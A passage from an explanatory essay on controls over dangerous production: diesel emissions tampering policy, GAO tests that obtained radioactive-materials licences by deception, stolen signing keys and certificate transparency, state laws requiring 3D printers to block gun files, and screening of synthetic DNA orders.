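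The Justice Department adopted her side's view before the appeals court had ruled. On 21 January 2026 it ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over this kind of tampering. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations, and that the EPA's career lawyers disagreed with the legal argument. The department's public reasons included the efficient use of resources and "avoiding overcriminalization", according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). In March a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to the company's law firm, Sidley (2026).

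President Trump also pardoned people who had already been sentenced. He pardoned the Wyoming mechanic Troy Lake in November 2025 and nine more people in July 2026, including Rudolf and Pierce. On 3 December 2026 he pardoned another nine, including Coiteux and her husband, according to ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026). Trump described the July group's offences as "fixing their car". Many convicted mechanics say they were helping people who couldn't afford to repair their pollution controls. That may be true of some small workshops, but it is a poor description of a company that sold a quarter of a million devices. Guillén notes that the EPA began its campaign against tampering during Trump's first term.

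Tampering is still illegal, and the government can seek civil penalties. But in a memorandum of 29 June 2026, the president told the EPA to consider making civil cases a lower priority too, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Presidential Memorandum and EPA Guidance on Vehicle Tampering* (2026). The White House's *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix* presents the policy as a way to reduce costs for drivers.

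The deterrent to tampering is weaker, though it is too early to say how much tampering has increased. Truck owners could already break the controls by buying a tuning firm's product, so much of the remaining deterrent was the legal risk to the firms. The government has now removed the criminal risk and may reduce the civil risk. The controls are therefore probably less secure than they were in 2025, even though the hardware on the trucks is the same.

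The government may also remove one of the controls. Many diesel trucks lose power if they run out of exhaust fluid or detect a fault in the system that uses it. This gives drivers a strong reason to keep the system working, but a failed sensor can slow a truck even when its emissions are clean. In July 2026 the EPA proposed ending these power cuts (Wolfe 2026, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*). The proposal was still awaiting a final decision in mid-November (Clark 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*).

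Eight environmental groups object that the power cuts are the main way to make drivers comply. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), they calculate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra pollution would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths by 2055. The 2% is an assumption, but the record on pickups suggests that it isn't far-fetched. That record also gives the EPA's side an argument. Some owners deleted their controls to avoid the cost and trouble of maintaining them, so fewer might want to remove the whole system if a failed sensor no longer slowed the truck. But owners could then stop buying the fluid without needing a tuning firm to help them.

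## Forged licences and stolen signing keys

Social engineering is one way to get a false approval. Volkswagen's engineers deceived the office that certified their cars, so they did not have to break the emissions controls. An intruder can also break into the approval authority's computers and issue his own approval. This is cracking, but he attacks a single office and does not tamper with the machines that accept its approvals.

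### Undercover tests of radioactive-materials licences

Nobody knows how often criminals deceive licensing offices, because those who succeed don't report it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has produced some of the best evidence by trying to deceive the offices itself. Hospitals, builders and oil companies use sealed radioactive sources, and a terrorist could scatter the same material with explosives in a "dirty bomb". Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 40 states that now issue licences in its place.

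An international scale sorts quantities of radioactive material into five categories. A category 3 quantity is enough to cause permanent injury, and a category 2 quantity is at least ten times as much. GAO reported on three rounds of tests.

| Report | Applications that won a licence | Suppliers that accepted a false licence | Material GAO could have bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | category 3 |
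| 2016 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | category 2, counting a purchase on the genuine licence |
| 2022 | none made | 2 of 3 | category 3 from each of two suppliers |

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how GAO investigators, working almost entirely from their office in Washington, set up two companies that existed only on paper. The NRC sent one company a licence about four weeks after it applied, without visiting. The investigators altered a copy to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them machines of a type used on building sites. One offered twice as many as they had asked for, at a discount. The other company applied to a state whose examiners always visited new applicants. GAO withdrew that application because it had no premises to show them.

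By the next test, regulators were supposed to visit every unknown applicant. GAO rented empty premises for three companies and deliberately did nothing to make them look like working businesses. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), two regulators refused a licence. One asked for business documents that didn't exist and could not confirm an employee's invented work history. The other wanted to see the safety equipment installed. At the third, an official accepted promises about what the company would do later and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. NRC reviews were evidently a poor guide to which regulators could be fooled. The one that issued the licence had earned satisfactory marks in all areas of its latest review, while one of the two that refused had recently been under special supervision because of problems with its licensing staff.

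White (2016), an NRC health physicist, replied that GAO had succeeded in only one case out of three. That is fair, and the visits clearly helped, but a real attacker could keep applying. Over the first two rounds, two of five applications succeeded. If each new application had an independent 40% chance, someone who applied in three states would get at least one licence with probability 1 − 0.6^3, or 78%. Five cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Even at 5%, 14 applications would give a better than even chance of getting at least one licence. Neither regulator that refused an application in 2016 treated it as a crime. One closed the file and the other asked for more information, which would help a liar prepare a better application.

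For the last test, GAO bypassed the regulators and forged the licences. It set up five shell companies in four states, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) includes photographs of the two deliveries, from November 2021 and March 2022. An investigator refused each delivery on arrival, so the material never left the control of the supplier or its shipper. A more careful foreign supplier asked the state regulator about the licence, and the regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI, which contacted GAO. In the terms used earlier for the nanofactory, the call made this attempt a likely capture rather than a harmless failure.

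### What the NRC changed

In 2007 the NRC suspended the issue of new licences of this type within days of hearing from GAO, and on 12 June it gave examiners extra criteria for deciding when to visit an applicant. After the 2016 test it retrained inspectors, and in 2019 it tightened the guidance on visits. It did much less about forged licences. Suppliers must check category 1 and 2 licences with a regulator or an official database, but for category 3 they need only keep a copy of the customer's licence.

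NRC staff drafted a rule in December 2022 that would have required the check for category 3 as well. The rule failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split 2–2, with one of the five seats vacant. By June the staff had no further plans for it, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024).

The NRC and GAO disagree mostly about what counts as harm. The NRC considers deaths and injuries from radiation, which would probably be few. GAO also counts evacuation, clean-up and lost business. In 2019 a contractor in Seattle accidentally released an amount of caesium too small even for category 3, and the accident cost $156 million. Sandia National Laboratories has estimated that a dirty bomb could cost $24 billion or more.

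NRC staff estimated that the fullest option for tracking category 3 sources and licences would cost about $11 million, plus $1.7 million a year, and judged that the risk did not justify it. That comes to $28 million over ten years. If an attack caused $24 billion of damage, the system would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one such attack during the decade by about 0.12 percentage points. Nobody can show that it would, but the staff's conclusion looks hard to defend if economic damage counts at all.

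In May 2025, GAO's list of nine priority recommendations to the NRC still included the category 3 check. By June 2026 the NRC had implemented none of the nine, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

The NRC is now moving to loosen these rules, under a 2025 executive order to cut its regulations. Its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposes to drop the requirements to check weekly that category 2 material is still there and to reinvestigate the backgrounds of people with unescorted access every ten years. The NRC argues that many category 2 sources are used daily, so their users would soon notice a loss. It also says that no reinvestigation has led an employer to withdraw someone's access since that requirement began in 2013.

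In May, NRC (2026) proposed letting users of certain equipment, including portable gauges, register and pay a fee instead of applying for an individual licence. The executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for final rules. Registered users would still face inspections and quantity limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026), and one gauge holds little material. But the fake company in GAO's 2007 investigation sought similar equipment, and the prospect of a visit before licensing stopped its other application. Unless regulators check new registrants with similar care, the change will make it easier for a fake company to obtain radioactive material.

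### How millions of machines can trust one key

A paper licence is easy to forge because the supplier cannot tell a genuine one from an altered one. A digital signature solves this problem. The approval authority keeps a secret signing key and builds the matching public key into every machine it controls, as console makers do for games.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. Suppose a standard calculation has reduced an approved file to the number 5. To sign it, the authority raises 5 to the power 7, which gives 78,125, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. A machine checks the signature by raising 14 to the power 3, which gives 2,744, and again taking the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 5, which matches the file's number. If someone changes the file,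 its number will almost certainly change too, and the check will fail.

Anybody can work out the secret key here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which no ordinary computer can factor in a useful time. So attackers usually try to steal the secret key, or break into the computer that is allowed to use it, rather than attack the mathematics. A single success lets them sign forgeries that every machine relying on that key will accept. A nanofactory that took its designs from one central library would have the same weakness.

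### DigiNotar, 2011

Web browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities, which sign certificates stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, to issue false certificates for Google and many other sites. Someone who had a false Google certificate and controlled part of the network could pose as Google and read a visitor's email, while the browser showed the usual sign of a secure connection.

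The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed one for google.com and told the public nothing. On 28 August a user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why his browser was warning him about Gmail. He was using Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used, and the false certificate didn't match it. By then the certificate had existed for seven weeks without DigiNotar or its auditors finding it.

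The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated and found 531 false certificates. Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had sent requests to check the false google.com certificate. DigiNotar had kept its signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, but this didn't stop the intruder, because he controlled the servers that sent it certificates to sign. He had also interfered with the records on those servers, so nobody could be sure the list of false certificates was complete.

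Browser makers responded by rejecting everything DigiNotar had signed, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the request of the Dutch government, which needed time to replace the DigiNotar certificates on its own websites. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2012 that the heads of public bodies had taken too little responsibility for digital security.

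A browser also trusts many authorities, and most of them can vouch for any site, so choosing even the most careful authority would not have protected Google from DigiNotar's mistakes. If there were 100 authorities, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 10%.

### Microsoft, 2023

Microsoft's email service lets a user in when it receives a signed token, a short file confirming that the user has logged in. In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft links to China began signing its own tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, tokens signed with it also opened company and government accounts. The group read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US Secretary of Commerce and the American ambassador in Beijing.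 It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

The State Department noticed the intrusions on 15 June, a month after the earliest known one. Its staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access that relied on detailed records Microsoft supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan. Microsoft then traced the intrusions to the key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, reported in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and had stopped altogether after the procedure contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic warning that an old key was still valid. The Board also found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, so the theft may have gone unnoticed for years.

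### Calling back, and imitated voices

The simplest defence against a forged approval is to check with the office that supposedly issued it. A call to the regulator would have exposed every forged licence in GAO's tests, but not the genuine licences that GAO obtained by lying in 2007 and 2016, because the regulator would have confirmed them. The genuine licences did at least limit what the holder could buy. Companies that make synthetic DNA face a similar difficulty when they check new customers.

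To reach the right office, the caller also has to use a number from an independent source, not from the document being checked. This matters more now that software can copy a voice from a short recording. In a study published in 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, played real and AI-generated voices to volunteers. The volunteers thought a voice and its AI copy were the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

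In June 2025 someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials called the attempt unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. But in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting in which all the other participants were fake. Offices should probably stop relying on recognising a familiar voice or face. An inspector who visits the applicant's premises is much harder to fool this way.

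### Requiring several people

An authority can also require at least two people for any approval. Suppose five people hold keys, each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, and each has a 10% chance of losing the key or being unavailable in an emergency. The table compares several rules.

| Rule | Chance that corrupt holders can approve something | Chance that nobody can approve anything |
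| --- | --- | --- |
| One holder only | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

If one of the five holders is already corrupt, he is certain to succeed under the "any one" rule. Under "three of five" he needs two accomplices among the other four, and there is only a 1.4% chance that they exist. The three-of-five rule is also more reliable than a single holder, so it is a much better compromise than splitting a code between two people who must both be present.

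The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979. If the secret is 7, the authority picks a random curve that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 2x + x², and gives each holder one point on it. The holders' values, for x from 1 to 5, are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can recover the secret. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a suitable curve through their points. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders and enormous numbers. Newer methods let the holders sign together without assembling the whole key in one place, where someone could steal it.

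ICANN, the organisation that runs the internet's domain name system, requires at least three of seven trusted outsiders to attend each ceremony where its master key is used for signing. In February 2020 it had to postpone a ceremony because a safe would not open.

These odds assume that the holders fail independently, and deception often breaks that assumption. If each of three holders has a 10% chance of believing a false application, and each checks it separately, all three will believe it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same forged file, all three could believe it one time in ten. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. The funds were in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer, but they all approved this one because the hackers had changed what appeared on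 their screens.

### Publishing everything the authority signs

After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system in which certificate authorities enter each certificate in public logs. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof that a log has accepted them. An intruder can still issue a false certificate, but browsers won't accept it unless the intruder publishes it in a log, where the website's owner can see it.

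The logs use a mathematical structure that makes it obvious if somebody removes or changes an old entry. The log's computer reduces each entry to a short code, then repeatedly combines the codes in pairs until one is left. Changing any entry changes that last code. Checking that a certificate is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n of these codes, so 30 are enough for a billion certificates.

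Publishing certificates in a log helps only if someone reads the log. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses without permission, starting in February 2024. The evidence had been public for up to 18 months. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring should have caught them.

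A public log would not have stopped the Microsoft intruders, because nobody publishes the tokens that open private mailboxes. Microsoft could have kept a private record of every token it issued and refused all others, but this would have worked only if the intruders couldn't alter the record. An authority that approves product designs couldn't safely publish a weapon's plans either, but it could publish a short code for each approved design, which machines could use to reject unlisted files. Outsiders could then count the approvals, but they couldn't tell whether an approved design was for something harmless or dangerous.

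## 3D printers that must refuse to make guns

A digital signature tells a machine who approved a file, but not what the file will make. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that would require 3D printers to check what they are about to print and refuse to print guns. A 3D printer builds objects from a digital design, usually in thin layers of melted plastic, and is the closest thing on sale to a household nanofactory. Neither requirement has started yet, and California's may never start.

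### A ban that police can hardly enforce

Many US states already ban printing a gun without a licence. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, counts eleven states that generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more that require them to have serial numbers (Lieb, 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*). But the printers sold in those states will print a gun as readily as any other object.

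Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) calls such bans "exceedingly difficult to enforce", because people make the guns in private with equipment that anyone can buy. A reliable basic printer costs about $250. Restricting the designs hasn't solved the problem either. Under federal law, a person who posts gun blueprints where foreigners can download them risks up to 20 years in prison, yet a 2023 study that Everytown cites found more than 1,000 different designs in 2,100 places online.

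The number of printed guns that criminals use is harder to determine. In 2017 police reported to the federal government that they had recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes, and in 2023 they reported nearly 27,500. But Lieb notes that the Department of Justice did not specify how many came from 3D printers. Many people assembled theirs from kits of factory-made parts, and some of the rise may reflect better reporting by police.

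Recoveries of 3D-printed guns in twenty cities rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, according to Everytown data cited in a press release from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features*. The release doesn't give the number of guns, so they could still be rare despite the elevenfold increase. Another study cited by Everytown found only 186 police encounters with 3D-printed guns worldwide between mid-2014 and August 2023. It must have missed many, and one encounter can involve many guns (police in New York State recovered over 100 from one man in 2024). Printed guns were probably a small part of the 27,500, but their share is likely to grow. A 2022 federal rule made kits harder to get, and Everytown argues that people who want untraceable guns are turning to printers instead.

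### What the two laws require

New York's governor signed the state's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the budget, which also created new crimes for printing guns and their parts, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg told ABC7 New York that the law could be "a complete game changer" (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026).

The central rule, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bans selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". The Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines this as technology that stops the printer from starting any job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The rule also covers computer-controlled machines that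 carve objects out of solid material.

California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on 26 September. The table compares the two laws, using the enacted Californian text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026).

| | New York | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the standard | a state agency, advised by a group of experts | the state Department of Justice, after the standards body ASTM International has published its own |
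| What could stop the requirement | the experts find that blocking isn't feasible | ASTM publishes nothing by July 2029, or its standard doesn't show that blocking is feasible |
| Start, if officials use all the time allowed | about mid-2029 | mid-2030 to mid-2032 |
| Who may still buy an unblocked printer | licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's approval | makers of props for the entertainment industry |

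New York's date is the sum of the deadlines in the law. The state had 90 days to convene its experts, who have a year to make recommendations. The agency then has nine months to turn these into rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that.

California legislators made the bill depend on ASTM late in the process. In June, the bill still required the state to publish standards by September 2028 and banned sales of printers without blocking technology from December 2029, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026). The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators replaced these dates with the ASTM condition, and LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026) dates the change to 17 August, two weeks before the final votes.

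ASTM had not written such a standard when the bill became law, according to Morales (2026) in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) predicts that ASTM never will, arguing that reliable detection is impossible, and calls the law "effectively neutered". Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) presents setting the standard as a chance for industry and technical experts to contribute.

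Stevenson may be right about the outcome, but he overstates the reason for it. A standard could set acceptable error rates, and the June version of the bill expressly ruled out requiring a perfect detection rate. A more likely obstacle is that ASTM relies on volunteer committees, and the companies that would bear the cost, which have little reason to hurry, can take part in them.

Press reports, including *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026), described existing printers as exempt. This is true for people who keep their machines, but the Californian rule covers anyone who sells a printer or transfers it "for consideration", meaning in return for something of value. The June version had an exception for second-hand machines, but the final text does not. As the law stands, once the rule starts, an owner could keep using an old printer or give it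 away, but could not sell it. The state may still add an exception. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about New York's bill, saying it would expose second-hand sellers to legal action.

### Breaking the control is not a new crime in California

The June version of AB 2047 made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking technology with intent to make guns, or to sell modified printers to help others make them illegally. The versions on CalMatters show that legislators had removed this offence by August. The enacted text contains no new crime, although GovBuddy's summary still describes one. Legislators also dropped a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for selling an unblocked printer.

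Losing the offence matters little to an owner who wants a gun, because making one without a licence is already a crime in California. The federal law against breaking digital locks might apply too. Losing the offence could matter more to businesses that sell unlocked printers, which resemble the firms that sold delete software for diesel pickups. California can still prosecute someone who knowingly helps another person make guns illegally, but the prosecutor has to prove that knowledge, and a seller could claim to serve hobbyists tired of having harmless jobs blocked.

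New York's enforcement also targets sellers. The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales and make the seller repay the money, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. The $5,000 penalty for each product applies only to a "gun industry member", a term that may not cover an ordinary printer company.

Opponents may also challenge these laws in court. The National Rifle Association told Lieb that such measures restrict law-abiding Americans' constitutionally protected activities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw little risk under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, because the bill regulates machines rather than guns. It concluded that the law on free speech is uncertain, though it saw an argument for the bill. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that the Constitution protects computer code only if the code expresses something, and the committee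 noted that blocking software arguably just operates a machine.

### How a printer could recognise a gun part

A printed object begins as a digital model of its surface. A program called a slicer cuts the model into layers and converts them into instructions for moving the print head. The printer's built-in software then follows the instructions. A detector could run in the slicer or in the printer, and the June version of California's bill allowed for both.

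A detector in the slicer can analyse the complete shape on a fast computer, but the printer must then reject instructions from every other slicer. A detector in the printer avoids this restriction, but it has to work out the shape from a long list of movements, and cheap printers don't have much computing power. A third option is to send each design to a company's server. Rory Mir of EFF warned in Lieb's report that this would put the privacy of people's artistic and commercial designs at risk.

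Wherever the detector runs, it compares the design with a library of known gun parts and blocks anything too similar. New York's law allows the state to build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized. The detector has to compare shapes, because an exact file comparison would miss any design that had been changed even slightly.

Computer scientists at Princeton published a simple way to do this in 2002. Their program picks many random pairs of points on an object's surface and measures how far apart each pair is. The proportions of short, medium and long distances make a rough fingerprint, which stays the same when the object is rotated. Suppose a gun part in the library has 20% short, 50% medium and 30% long distances. The table compares it with two other invented objects.

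| Object | Short | Medium | Long | Total difference from the gun part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered gun part | 25% | 45% | 30% | 5 + 5 + 0 = 10 |
| Harmless bracket | 22% | 46% | 32% | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 |

The bracket is closer to the original than the altered gun part is, so any cut-off that catches the altered part will also block the bracket. Modern systems use far more detailed fingerprints and would probably tell these two apart. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that "geometric search is mature" and ready for this use. Physna could profit from the mandate, but he may still be right. The more serious difficulty is that people who print guns illegally have good reason to disguise the parts, a problem an engineer doesn't face when searching a company's catalogue for a similar bolt.

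Better measurements also can't determine what an object is for. That depends on its material, the parts around it and what the owner intends, but the detector examines only its shape. A plastic tube might be part of a gun or a garden sprinkler. Mir gives the example of an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a part that converts a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun, and Stevenson points out that a model of a hand drill looks somewhat like a weapon. A solid toy pistol has the outline of a gun but can't fire anything.

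Phoenix and Treder's nanofactory would avoid this problem by refusing every design that the authority had not approved. The American laws instead let a printer make anything that doesn't resemble a known gun part. This suits a machine that people buy to make their own inventions, but a gun design unlike any in the library will probably get through until somebody adds it.

### How many harmless jobs would it stop?

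Even a very accurate detector would block more harmless jobs than gun parts, because so few people print guns. As an invented example, suppose that one print job in 100,000 is a gun part and that the detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless jobs. Ten million jobs would then include 100 gun parts, and the detector would block about 10,000 harmless jobs, or about 100 for each gun part.

In general, let p be the share of jobs that are gun parts, s the share of gun parts that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless jobs that it blocks. The number of harmless jobs blocked for each gun part caught is

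f × (1 − p) / (s × p).

With the figures above and a detector that catches every gun part, this comes to 100. If the detector catches only half of them, the number doubles to 200. With perfect detection, f would have to fall to one in 100,000 to bring the number down to one.

A typical owner might find this bearable. Someone who prints 200 objects a year would have a harmless job blocked about once every five years, much less often than prints fail for ordinary reasons. But someone who makes pipe fittings or theatre props could have harmless jobs blocked every week. Neither state's printer provisions include an appeal process for owners, although the rules could add one.

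The false positives create a bigger problem if printers report blocked jobs to the police. As with the nanofactory, reporting would discourage repeated attempts, while refusal alone would not. But with the figures used here, about 99% of reports would concern innocent people. Officers would soon stop following them up, or would search many homes for nothing. Neither state's printer provisions require such reports, and legislators were probably wise to leave them out.

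In *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026), EFF bases its opposition partly on the same point, calling gun printing rare, impractical and already outlawed. The rarer gun printing is, the more harmless jobs a detector will stop for each gun part it catches.

### Why banknotes are easier to recognise

Many colour copiers already refuse to copy money. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that a Xerox copier reacted to a pattern of small circles that appears on euro notes and many other currencies. Central banks also gave companies software that detects banknotes, and Adobe had built it into its image editor Photoshop by early 2004. Manufacturers adopted these controls voluntarily.

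A copier detects banknotes by a mark that the central bank chose for the purpose and put on every note, so it doesn't have to determine whether a piece of paper could work as money. The mark hardly ever appears by accident, so there are few false positives. A forger also has good reason to reproduce it, because a fake note has to look like a real one to fool a shopkeeper. A printed gun, however, doesn't have to look like any other gun, and its designer won't add a mark that stops it from being printed.

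Even with these advantages, the controls in copiers and printers haven't ended forgery. The European Central Bank reported that about 554,000 counterfeit euro notes were withdrawn from circulation in 2024, or roughly 18 for every million genuine ones. The controls make it hard for an office worker to copy a note on impulse, but they do much less to stop a gang with its own equipment.

### Who would still be able to print a gun

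Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the legislation in both states but that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. The California Rifle & Pistol Association told the Senate committee that skilled people can modify the printer and that others will buy one in another state. EFF adds that people can build a printer from widely available equipment.

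The control will be easy to avoid at first because today's 3D printers don't have to have a detector. Decker estimates that there are more than 3 million 3D printers in the world, compared with about 30,000 in 2012. If owners scrapped a fifth of the old printers each year after the rules began, 33% would still be in use after five years and 11% after ten, and people who wanted to print guns would presumably keep theirs working longer.

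Altered designs could cause a break-once problem. If someone modified a gun part so that a detector missed it, others could download the file and print it on any printer with the same detector. Everytown reports that one popular pistol design has had more than 15,000 downloads from a single site. The state could add the new version to its library, much as Nintendo repairs its consoles, but the update would work only on printers that receive it.

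Everytown's best argument concerns people who are not specialists. Police in Detroit found a 14-year-old running a gun-printing business at home, and an 18-year-old in San Jose had 27 finished or nearly finished guns and two printers in his bedroom. A printer's refusal might stop a curious teenager, but probably not one who already belonged to an online group that shares gun designs. Everytown itself describes such groups as skilled and well organised. The mandate could therefore still be worthwhile for reducing casual gun printing, even if it did little about organised sellers.

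The benefit must be weighed against the burden on people who print other things. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* expects some brands to leave the state rather than redesign their printers. Printers with open-source designs, which anyone may copy and change, might become unusable there. A company could sell file checking as a service, but it might charge for every job. New York's rules have not yet taken effect, but Mir (2026), in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, already urges other states not to copy them.

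Both laws also leave room for deception. New York's attorney general must check a gunsmith's state and federal licences before authorising the purchase of an unblocked printer. This is stricter than the rule for smaller radioactive sources, though a printer shop would still need to confirm that the authorisation was genuine. California exempts printers "used exclusively" for making props, but a shop has little evidence of how a printer will be used beyond what the customer says. Impostors might claim to be developing detection software to get access to New York's library of gun files. They would gain little from designs that are already online, but the scans of seized guns might include designs that aren't available there.

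Manufacturers could weaken the control too. California may let them certify their own printers, and they have a commercial reason to make the detector lenient, because customers will complain when it blocks a harmless bracket but not when it misses a gun. This cheating should be easier to catch than Volkswagen's on emissions tests, because an inspector can buy a printer in a shop and send it a few hundred known gun files, along with altered versions that the manufacturer has never seen.

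## Screening of orders for synthetic DNA

Unlike a 3D printer, a DNA synthesiser can control where each molecule goes, though only for one family of molecules. It builds a strand from chemical units called nucleotides, in the order the customer specifies. DNA has four kinds of nucleotide, which scientists write as the letters A, C, G and T, so a design is a string of letters. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that researchers can write a design on a computer and order the DNA like any other laboratory supply. No other industry works so much like Phoenix and Treder's nanofactory, because a general-purpose machine receives a file and somebody has to decide which files to reject.

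Companies that make DNA to order for vaccine researchers could also supply someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus. By 2002, chemists had built a disease-causing virus from its published sequence. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as the event that started private efforts to prevent misuse. In 2006, the *Guardian* newspaper bought a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA from a company that had not vetted the order properly.

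A virus copies itself, as a nanofactory could, but a DNA synthesiser can't make another synthesiser. Someone who obtained a forbidden strand would also have to do difficult laboratory work before it could hurt anyone.

### The two checks

A careful supplier checks both the order and the customer. Sequence screening compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. The supplier can do both itself or pay a specialist company to help.

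Screening software examines an order through a window that moves along the strand one letter at a time. The US government's 2024 framework set the window at 200 nucleotides, with a change to 50 planned for October 2026. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), suppliers could use commercial, open-source or in-house software. An order of L letters contains

L − w + 1

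windows of length w. An order of 1,000 letters therefore has 801 windows of 200 letters, or 951 windows of 50. The shorter window can find smaller pieces of a dangerous gene.

There are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible DNA sequences of 50 letters, so an order will almost never match a hazard by chance. Most false positives occur because a harmless microbe shares genes with a dangerous relative, or because a researcher needs a harmless part of a dangerous microbe. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk.

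As with gun detection in 3D printers, honest people will trigger most alarms. But a DNA supplier can call the customer and ask what the order is for, and a vaccine laboratory should have a good answer. This customer check makes the false alarms from a sensitive sequence check much easier to tolerate.

It also gives buyers a chance to lie. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposed law, would require sellers of listed material to ask for proof of identity, the buyer's affiliation, documents about the institution and the intended use. Sellers would also have to treat some circumstances as suspicious, such as an unexplained delivery to a home address. GAO's investigators obtained a radioactive-materials licence with an empty office and invented plans, and a DNA company's sales staff may not be harder to fool. The European proposal would let national inspectors make test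 purchases, which is probably the best way to test whether staff can be fooled.

An insider is harder to stop, because a scientist at a real institute with a suitable laboratory could answer almost every question truthfully and lie only about what the DNA was for.

### When one supplier doesn't screen

Companies began to screen orders voluntarily in the late 2000s. The larger ones formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which adopted a common procedure partly to stop customers from shopping around for a lenient supplier. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that screening was common among major companies by 2024 but inconsistent among smaller ones.

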